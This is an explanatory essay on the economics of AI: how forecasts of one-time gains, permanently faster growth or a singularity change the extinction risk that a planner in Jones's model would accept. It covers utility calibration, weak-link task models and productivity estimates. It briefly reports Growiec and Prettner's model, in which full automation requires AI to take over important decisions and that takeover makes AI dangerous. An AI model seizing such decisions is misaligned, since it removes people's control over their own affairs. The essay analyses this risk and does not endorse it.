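# One-time gains, faster growth or a singularity: how models of AI's economic benefit change the extinction risk worth accepting

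## How the trade-off between AI's benefits and extinction risk is set up

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to weigh its possible benefits against the risk that it kills everyone, usually through a thought experiment. A planner acting for the whole population must decide whether to adopt a powerful AI. The AI causes human extinction with probability δ and otherwise makes people much richer. The economists ask how large δ can be before the planner should refuse.

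The extinction risk worth accepting depends partly on how much richer AI would make people, and forecasts of that vary widely. In Jones, Sacher and colleagues' (2026) scenarios for the years to 2030, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth at the low end, while at the high end the economy grows by 15% a year. Some theorists go further and consider growth so fast that income becomes infinite at a finite date.

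Most of this work starts from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in December 2024. The problem is whether to develop AI that would raise growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but carries a small one-time chance of killing everyone. In a later set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

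Jones models the choice in two ways. In the first, the planner decides how many years to run the AI, and each extra year brings more growth and more danger. In the second, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it, and all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. The second version is more useful for comparing forecasts because it gives a single number for each one, the largest risk worth taking.

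The problem is deliberately simple. The planner cannot wait for a safer system or spend money on making this one safer, and Jones acknowledges both omissions. The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk than the one in the model.

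### Utility and the zero point at death

To weigh income against survival, the planner needs a common unit. Economists use utility, a number for how good a year is for the person living it. A utility function u(c) gives that number for each level of c, the person's yearly spending on goods and services. Utility rises with consumption, but by less and less. As Jones puts it in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, an extra thousand dollars means a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one.

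How quickly the function flattens is the most important assumption in the whole exercise. Economists usually describe it with one number, the curvature γ (gamma), and assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ). If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is then worth half as much as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. The utility function with this property is:

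u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ is 1

Economists call it CRRA utility, for "constant relative risk aversion", because someone with these preferences feels the same about gambling a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. The second line is log utility (with the natural logarithm), under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69. With γ = 2, the part of utility that varies is −1/c. Starting from c = 1, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so all possible doublings together add no more than 1. For any γ above 1, utility also has a ceiling, the constant ū. For γ of 1 or less there is no ceiling, which matters a great deal once consumption can grow without limit.

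In most of economics, ū doesn't affect choices, because adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. Here ū matters because one of the outcomes is death, which must also be assigned a utility. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2013), an earlier paper on dangerous technologies in general, explains the consequences most clearly. It sets the utility of death to zero. Any other number would do as well, but with this choice a life worth living must have utility above zero. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption. Without a positive ū to offset it, the planner would prefer extinction to life at any level of consumption.

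### What a year of life is worth

So ū has to be positive, but how large? Jones picks the value that makes people in the model care about survival as much as real people seem to. For this he uses the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Someone who loses a year of life loses u(c) of utility. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one extra dollar, converts the loss into dollars, and dividing again by c gives v, the loss in years of consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth just what a person spends in it. If utility flattens as consumption rises, a year is normally worth more, because the first dollars spent (on food and shelter) bring far more utility than the last.

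The evidence for v comes from the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones spreads that $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. This is a little over 6 times average annual consumption in the United States, which he puts at around $40,000, so he uses v = 6.

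Both of his inputs now look low, though by similar proportions. Consumption per person was $58,499 in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures*. For the same year, the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is updated annually, puts the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million. Over 40 years, those figures give a v of about 5.9. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) keeps the $10 million value but raises consumption to $56,000. A remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of the 40 years. Six is therefore a reasonable figure, but equally defensible inputs can give one a quarter lower.

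The value of v determines the constant ū. If we measure consumption in units of today's American average, so that c = 1 now, ū is 6 with log utility, 7 with γ = 2 and 6.5 with γ = 3.

With these numbers, utility falls to zero at one seventh of today's average consumption when γ = 2, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure, and at about $11,000 when γ = 3. Below those levels, the function implies that life is worse than death. Jones acknowledges that such a level exists and sets it aside as very low, but billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and most of them would surely disagree that their lives are worse than death. It is safest to read the calibration as describing the average American, and to be wary of applying it to anyone much poorer.

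Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, fix the zero point differently, by giving a utility of zero to the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. The value of a year of life then follows from how far people live above subsistence, rather than from data on what they pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the curvature in these functions describes how an individual trades off spending at different times, and that it isn't obvious that the same number should determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts. This warning applies equally to Jones's model. They find only a few earlier papers that use CRRA utility this way, and they advise caution about their own results.

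### Discounting and the risk cutoff

The planner cares about the whole future, so the next step is to add up utility over time. Jones sums the utility of everyone alive at each date and gives later dates less weight. After adjusting for changes in population, utility t years from now has the weight e^(−rt), where the effective discount rate is

r = ρ − b + m

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future simply because it is later, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births lower r because they add people to enjoy the future, and deaths raise r. Jones sets ρ − b to 1% and m to 1%, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, so r is 2%. At that rate, utility 35 years away counts half as much as the same amount today, and a constant stream of utility lasting forever is worth 50 times one year of it.

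He also assumes that without AI, consumption per person would grow by 2% a year, roughly the historical US rate. The full baseline calibration is therefore v = 6, r = 2%, and 2% growth without AI.

If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, total welfare W for each person alive today (later generations included) has a simple form:

W = ū/r − 1/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)], when γ is above 1

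W = ū/r + g/r², when γ is 1

In the baseline without AI, W is 350 with log utility, 325 with γ = 2 and about 317 with γ = 3. The unit is one year of today's consumption, valued at the margin. Being alive at today's standard of living contributes 6/0.02 = 300 to each total, and future growth contributes the rest.

The decision itself is now short. Call welfare without AI W₀ and welfare with a successful AI W₁. Extinction has a utility of zero, so adopting the AI gives expected welfare of (1 − δ) × W₁, and the planner should adopt if that is more than W₀. The two options are equally good at the risk cutoff:

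δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁

In a made-up example where welfare is 100 without AI and 125 with it, the cutoff is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. At a 10% risk of extinction, adoption gives expected welfare of 112.5, more than the 100 without AI. At a 30% risk it gives 87.5, so the planner should refuse.

So much care went into ū because a higher value of life makes the planner more cautious, even if the economic forecast stays the same. In the same example, suppose being alive were worth 100 more in both cases, so that welfare is 200 without AI and 225 with it. AI still adds 25, but the cutoff falls to about 11% because there is more to lose.

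The cutoff is the highest risk worth accepting, and the actual risk from AI has to be estimated separately. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

### Three paths for consumption

To calculate the remaining term, W₁, the planner needs a forecast of consumption if the AI works. The literature contains three main kinds of forecast. In the table, consumption today is 1, g₀ is the 2% growth rate without AI, and the values of λ, g₁ and T are illustrative.

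| Path | Consumption after t years | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | e^(g₀t) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| One-time gain (λ = 1.5) | λ × e^(g₀t) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Growth acceleration (g₁ = 10%) | e^(g₁t) | 2.7 | 55 |
| Singularity (T = 30) | e^(g₀t) before date T, infinite from T | 1.2 | infinite |

The differences are easiest to see on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes, so steady growth is a straight line. American income per person since the late nineteenth century looks close to a straight line. Jones draws it with a slope of 2.0% a year, and Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put growth from 1870 to 2024 at about 1.9% a year. The line is less straight over a longer span because growth sped up sharply with the Industrial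 Revolution, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

A one-time gain raises the line without changing its slope, so the new path stays parallel to the old one. A growth acceleration starts from the same point as the old line but climbs more steeply, so the gap keeps widening. In the table's example, it overtakes the one-time gain after about five years. In models that produce a singularity, the curve gets steeper until it is vertical at date T. The formula in the table simplifies this by keeping the old growth rate until T, and Jones simplifies further by setting T at the moment of adoption.

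A one-time gain that arrives gradually can look like faster growth. In one of the futures that Wynne and Derr sketch, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for ten years. If growth then returns to its old rate, income stays about 3% above its old trend, which is a one-time gain with λ = 1.03. A forecast of faster growth over the next ten years is therefore not enough to tell the two paths apart without a forecast of growth after that.

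The third path can be useful even if consumption can never become infinite. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of their review, say that basic physics rules out both infinite consumption and exponential growth that continues forever, which the other two paths assume. They treat both as benchmarks that a real economy might resemble for some time, until land, energy or something else runs short. They also describe an intermediate case in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit but income is finite at every date.

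All of these paths are forecasts about the economy, and evidence on automation, research and investment can count for or against them. The curvature γ concerns how much better a person's life is at 55 times today's consumption than at twice today's consumption, which growth statistics can't settle. Someone who expects 10% growth and someone who expects a 3% gain can both hold that γ is 2. Economists try to infer γ from how people behave, but that evidence comes from ordinary incomes and risks.

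## The case that AI raises income once

American income per person has stayed close to a trend of 2% annual growth for 150 years, while the country adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these inventions also made research more productive, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it quite possible that AI will be the exception, but he takes the record seriously. If AI is like these earlier inventions, its benefit will be a one-time gain.

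Computing is the most striking case. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. The economics blog Conversable Economist asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted had they known how cheap computing would become. They could reasonably have predicted an economy changed beyond recognition, but they would have been wrong.

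Computers raised US productivity growth only temporarily. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reports that US labor productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007 and 1.0% from 2008 to 2017. If computers caused the whole rise of 0.8 percentage points, twelve years of it left productivity about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, a one-time gain with λ = 1.1. Electricity had a similar effect in Europe, where growth was 1.3 points higher between 1921 and 1932 and then fell back, for a gain of about 17%. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of this pattern, because the bulb's effect on growth faded once everyone had one.

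Such a boost from AI would still be worth having. Syverson (2026) calculates that a lasting rise in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would make income per person 7% higher after ten years, and notes that earlier technology booms were larger.

Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from slowing down. If so, 2% growth depends on a steady supply of them, and AI may be the next one. Growth without AI would then fall below the 2% assumed in the baseline calibration, and a future in which growth stayed at 2% with AI would still be better than one without it.

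### Weak links

The historical record can't settle the question alone, because every earlier machine left a great deal of work to people and AI might not. The stronger argument explains why an enormous improvement in one technology does so little for the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as the result of many tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and it determines how far the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, so a limited supply of any one task keeps total output finite even if all the others become free and unlimited.

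At σ = 1/2, the arithmetic is the same as for a journey. Suppose a flight takes up 40% of the time from door to door. However fast the plane became, the traveler would still spend the other 60% in taxis and queues, and so could make at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many trips.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Let p = (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Total output Y then satisfies

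Y^p = a·X^p + b·Z^p

where Z is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, X is the output of all the others, and a and b are fixed weights. In competitive markets, each term on the right, divided by Y^p, equals that group's share of total costs. If the AI tasks have cost share s, then a·X^p = (1−s)·Y^p. Now let AI become infinitely productive, so that Z goes to infinity. Because p is negative, Z^p falls to zero, and only the X term remains. The new level of output, Y′, satisfies Y′^p = (1−s)·Y^p, which gives

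Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This ratio is the λ of a one-time gain. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 1/2 an infinite supply of perfect software would make the country about 2% richer. The gain is small because people spend little on software compared with everything else, which suggests that a shortage of software isn't the main thing holding the economy back.

Cognitive work offers a much larger potential gain. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does half of that work, everything a remote worker could do at a computer, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by only roughly 18% (more precisely, about 19%). The table gives the factor by which output rises in each case.

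| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labor | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In the bottom row, people permanently keep 5% of tasks and machines do the rest. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for the tasks people keep include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If these tasks account for 5% of costs, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

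That rate is a guess, though it fits their finding that people have hardly improved at given tasks since 1950, and it is well below 2%. For growth to return to its old rate after a one-time gain, there must therefore be something besides weak links, such as a continuing supply of inventions that help people with the tasks only people can do.

### The evidence on substitution

These results are sensitive to σ, but economists have mostly estimated a slightly different quantity, how easily capital replaces labor. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such estimates by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for a mean of 0.3, and newer work by Young (0.4 to 0.5) and by Oberfield and Raval (0.5 to 0.7). Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ because firms use machines for more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are.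 If σ were as high as 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive labor would multiply output by about 2.6.

The other evidence is computers' share of US income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. We should expect this when σ is below 1, because the price of an abundant input then falls faster than its quantity rises. Firms also gave computers more tasks over this period, which by itself would have raised the share.

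It seems safe, then, to put σ below 1 for the changes economists have seen so far. It is much harder to know whether σ would stay below 1 if a third of the economy became infinitely productive, since people might reorganize work around whatever had become free. If they did, the gain could be much larger, because the exponent σ/(1−σ) grows without limit as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.9, automating half of all labor multiplies output by 38, and at σ = 1, infinite software alone makes output infinite.

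### Estimates for the next decade

No AI will be infinitely productive in the next ten years, and for that period economists usually use a simpler rule, Hulten's theorem (1978), which applies to small improvements. To calculate the gain in an economy's productivity, one multiplies the cost saving in each task by that task's share of GDP and adds up the results. The value of σ doesn't affect the total, because small savings barely change which tasks are scarce.

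The best-known estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. He multiplies four numbers. The first is the share of the economy exposed to AI. It draws on a study in which GPT-4 rated how much of each of some 19,000 work tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu counts only tasks rated above half, which make up 20% of the economy when weighted by wages. The second is the share of exposed tasks in which using AI would be profitable within ten years, which a study of computer vision suggests is 23%. The third is the saving in labor costs, 27%, which averages the results of an experiment with professionals who wrote with ChatGPT (40%) and a trial among customer-service agents (14%). The fourth is labor's share of costs in the industries concerned, 53.5%.

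The product is a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. That gain is spread over ten years, at about 0.06 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks with clear measures of success. Tasks such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client are harder for AI to learn. He assumes AI saves about a quarter as much on these harder tasks, which lowers the total to 0.53%. Once he allows for extra investment, his estimates of the gain in GDP run from about 0.9% to 1.6%, so λ is roughly 1.01.

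Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and get a result ten times larger.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Most of the gap comes from the top two rows. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require, a looser test than asking what AI can do in each task. Their 50% reflects the falling price of computing, about 22% a year, which should make AI worth using in more places. Acemoglu had already argued that cheaper chips don't cut the cost of programming or data, and that his total would reach only 0.9% if the cost of automating tasks fell by 10% a year. Aghion and Bunel seem closer to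 the truth here, because it is hard to believe that AI will be worth using in no more tasks in 2034 than in 2024. But a 40% saving looks generous for such a broad set of jobs. They give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year around their central figure of 0.68, and the low end is Acemoglu's estimate.

The disagreement is smaller for the planner than it looks. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from automating goods and services to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, so they too forecast a one-time gain, with λ at about 1.07. Haskel and Corrado cite a range of forecasts up to 3.5 points a year, but even that boost would give a λ of only 1.4 if it lasted ten years and then stopped.

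Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed since 2024. His first draft, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated gains of 0.71% and 0.55%, compared with 0.66% and 0.53% in the published paper. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Acemoglu still expects a gain of about 0.55% over a decade, from profitable automation of about 5% of tasks. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, and that current models still do too much real work badly.

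Others have updated Acemoglu's inputs, and most get larger gains than he does. His 27% cost saving comes from experiments with tools from the first years of generative AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces it with a projected productivity boost of 175%. Multiplied by 19.9% of tasks and a labor share of 57%, this gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. That is too high, because Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, not a productivity boost. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much cuts the labor cost of each unit by 64%, and using 64% in the formula gives a gain of about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gets 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year from the same framework and usage data from its model Claude. A study for the OECD, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points.

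### A fixed set of tasks

The ten-year estimates and the weak-links formula both assume that AI takes over a certain set of tasks and then stops. The main objection to the one-time view is that the set will keep growing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about very fast growth, accepts that tasks depend on one another, but in its illustration full automation still raises output 100-fold whatever the value of σ. A lower σ only delays more of the increase until the end, when machines take over the final tasks and remove the final bottlenecks. On this account, a small gain from automating half of all labor is no evidence that automating the rest will also bring little.

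Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the critics. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Had the share stayed at a third, with machines improving just as fast at the tasks they already did, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. These figures are rough, because an AI research tool labeled the tasks, a measurement the two economists call "heroic". The loss also drops to 57% if σ is 0.1. Even so, both figures indicate that past growth came largely from giving machines new tasks.

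The formula also understates the gains because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so the people whom AI replaces contribute nothing. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved into the other half of labor's tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. If only 5% of tasks were left, moving every worker into them would multiply the gain of 3.6 by about another 13. Few people could switch so easily, but some would, so the figures in the first table are better read as low estimates of the gains from infinite automation, which would still be one-time gains.

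Defenders of the one-time view can answer that some tasks will stay hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities. AI can't create land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist notes, and organizations and laws change slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas regard growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years as extremely unlikely, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But their baseline is growth of 4% to 5%, far more than Acemoglu expects, and they make no claim about what happens by the end of the century. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones and Tonetti in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to arrive much sooner than they do.

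The one-time view depends most on some essential tasks never being automated. If all of them are eventually automated, even slowly, the question of whether growth will speed up permanently is only postponed. Jones and Tonetti simulate both cases. Research is the most important task to consider because new ideas raise productivity in every other task. Acemoglu leaves AI's effect on science out of his estimate because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, but they expect that automating the production of ideas would permanently raise the growth rate, by an amount they find hard to quantify.

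## The case that AI raises the growth rate for good

If AI takes over research as well as production, its benefits might keep growing after everyone has adopted it. Economists have described two ways AI could permanently raise the growth rate. It could add researchers much faster than human population growth ever did, or machines could replace labor so completely that the economy grows as fast as it can build more machines.

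### A growing population of AI researchers

In modern growth theory, income per person rises in the long run because researchers discover ideas that everyone can use. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe this with a standard equation:

dA/dt = k × R^η × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent η (eta) measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and φ (phi) measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

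Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, k × R^η × A^(φ−1). As A grows, the last term shrinks, so growth slows down unless research effort keeps rising. The two forces balance when

growth rate of ideas = η/(1−φ) × growth rate of research effort

Korinek and colleagues put the fraction at about 0.35, using earlier estimates of how quickly ideas have become harder to find. On this account, more researchers make people richer, but growth becomes permanently faster only if the number of researchers grows faster. In the scenario where growth reaches 15% by 2030, AI raises research effort by about a third. If the increase stopped there, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, and growth would then return to its old rate. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6% larger, because ideas take decades to build up.

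But the number of automated researchers could keep growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency improvements in AI systems to population growth, because more efficient systems let the same computers run more automated researchers. In this kind of model, a fixed number of automated researchers couldn't sustain exponential growth, no matter how capable they were.

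Jones notes that reaching 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as before. If the economy grows 0.35 times as fast as research effort, research effort must grow about 6% a year to sustain 2% growth and about 29% a year to sustain 10%. At 29%, it doubles every two and a half years and is roughly 300 times larger after 20 years. No human population could sustain that growth, but a population of AI systems might.

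Growth would take years to reach 10%. Suppose twice the research effort produces new ideas twice as fast (η = 1), and total research effort suddenly starts growing by 29% a year. Growth in ideas would then rise from 2% to about 5% after five years and 8% after ten. In practice the rise would take longer, because AI would at first be a small part of total research. The argument also requires AI to do all the essential parts of research, since any part left to people would limit overall progress.

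Jones uses 10% as an assumption rather than a forecast. He describes it as giving AI "the benefit of the doubt" to see how much risk would be acceptable if the technology turned out to be extraordinarily useful.

### Machines that replace all labor

Growth could also speed up without any new ideas. In today's economy, adding machines brings diminishing returns because people have to operate them. A builder who already has one excavator gets little from a second. As the number of machines per worker rises, each one adds less, until new investment only just replaces the machines that wear out. But an excavator that needs no driver brings its own labor with it, and the hundredth can be as useful as the first. If this were true of every machine, output would be proportional to capital, and

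growth rate = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation rate

The saving rate is the share of output that people invest in new machines, and the depreciation rate is the share of machines that wear out each year.

Growiec and Prettner derive this result from a model in which production needs both hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Today people supply much of the software by thinking, and the number of people limits how much thinking gets done. Programs can run on as many chips as the economy builds. Once they can replace human thinking entirely, hardware and software both grow with the stock of capital, and population no longer limits growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reaches a similar conclusion by counting AI systems as extra workers. It finds that growth could become very fast even if doubling every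 input only doubles output.

The condition is strict, because management and politics also involve thinking. Growiec and Prettner argue that full automation therefore requires AI to take over the important decisions, and in their model this takeover makes AI dangerous. Without a takeover, they assume growth of 1.75% a year.

The table works through the formula with round numbers. The first row resembles a rich economy today.

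| Saving rate | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Depreciation rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.35 | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | $1.25 | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | $0.50 | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | $0.80 | 15% | 25% |

Full automation would stop returns from diminishing, but the first row shows that this alone isn't enough for rapid growth. Growth of 20% would require people to save far more or machines to produce far more for their cost. In the second row, a machine produces output equal to its own price in less than ten months.

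Saving more means consuming less at first. Moving from the first row to the third cuts consumption from 80% of output to 50%, but consumption would catch up with its old path in less than three years. Growiec and Prettner leave out this initial drop by starting the fast path at today's level of consumption, which seems a harmless simplification.

It matters more whether people's consumption would grow as fast as machine output. In slides on monetary policy, the economist Anton Korinek describes a fast-growing machine economy alongside a human economy, where goods that need a "human touch" are the bottleneck while machine-made goods keep getting cheaper.

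### Where the 20–30% comes from

Growiec and Prettner assume that a fully automated economy would eventually grow as fast as its stock of computing power, rather than calculating the growth rate from saving, productivity and depreciation. They put the historical growth of that stock at 20–30% a year and attribute it to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

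In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and asks how likely the world is to cross that threshold by 2100. Growiec and Prettner, who cite Davidson, treat 20–30% as plausible but test rates from 5% to 40%.

The wide range is easier to defend than the central figure. Computing power has grown at this pace for decades while the economy grew far more slowly. For total output to keep up with computing, the stock of robots, factories and power stations would also have to grow by 20–30% a year, or become much more productive. Moore's Law describes chips, so it gives little evidence of how quickly people or machines can build the rest.

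Other work on full automation produces much smaller estimates. A report from the research organization RAND compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them completely. In its simulations, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, with a median difference of 2.6. RAND treats even this increase as an upper bound, because it assumes that the AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully.

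### Who expects growth this fast

The most prominent forecasts come from people at AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible". He attributed the suggestion to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but that essay describes 20% as a "dream scenario" for developing countries, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Amodei's precedent is the growth of about 10% a year in several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. Those economies were catching up with richer countries and could adopt existing technology, which the richest countries can't do.

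Moll and Imas collect several bolder predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas interpret Douglas's remark as growth of 100% a year, though growth of about 15% a year would also double the economy twice in a decade.

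Some economists consider similar growth rates without predicting them. Korinek's scenarios reach 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the 15% scenario he and Jones helped build would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

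The model stops in 2030, so the 15% figure could equally be part of a large one-time gain. Almost all of the acceleration comes from AI taking over a rising share of cognitive work, and new ideas add less than 1% to labor productivity. But the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up, and Korinek and colleagues think its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

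### Physical limits and slow adoption

Growth at these rates would soon put great pressure on energy and materials. At 25% a year, an economy is 9 times larger after ten years and about 800 times larger after 30. If each unit of output took as much energy as it does now, energy use would rise by the same factors. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that electricity supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturization could slow AI down, but argue that enough investment can overcome some of these constraints and that AI might itself bring breakthroughs such as fusion power. They assume in their model that energy and other equipment keep pace with computing.

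That assumption is reasonable for a few years of fast growth, but much less so for a century. A temporary acceleration could still be very valuable. Even if growth fell back to 2% after forty years at 10%, people would be far richer than most of the estimated one-time gains would make them.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to permanently faster growth, because it mainly affects when the growth begins. People at Anthropic disagree about how slow adoption will be. Jack Clark, a cofounder, expects AI to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that change would be "extremely fast, but not instant". He said a large firm has to get a new tool through legal and security checks, justify the cost and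 roll it out to thousands of employees. But he thinks these delays only postpone the change, since startups can help slow firms adopt AI or take their customers.

Amodei's main evidence is that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This shows that some customers adopt AI very quickly, but we can't infer from it how quickly hospitals or building firms will reorganize their work around AI. For the planner, a delay matters less than a lower growth rate. At a discount rate of 2%, a benefit that arrives ten years late loses about 18% of its value.

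### Growth on a knife-edge

A more theoretical objection is that constant growth requires an unlikely coincidence. Suppose the stock of ideas follows

dA/dt = k × A^x

where x measures how strongly ideas speed up the discovery of more ideas, including through any AI researchers they make possible. If x is exactly 1, growth is constant. If x is below 1, growth fades, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates until A is infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that economists call the middle case a "knife-edge solution", because x seems so unlikely to be exactly 1.

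With a fixed number of researchers and a fixed level of AI, x equals φ. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) shows that when φ is 1, a one-time improvement in AI permanently raises the growth rate, even if the number of researchers never increases again. When φ is below 1, growth lasts only if AI keeps improving or the number of researchers keeps growing. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find suggests that φ is well below 1.

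If x is close to but not exactly 1, constant growth is a fair approximation for a few decades, but the error grows with time. Suppose ideas are already growing at 10% a year. With x at 0.9, growth falls to about 7% after 40 years and 5% after a century. With x at 1.1, it rises to about 17% after 40 years, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 100. With x at 1.5, the stock becomes infinite after 20 years.

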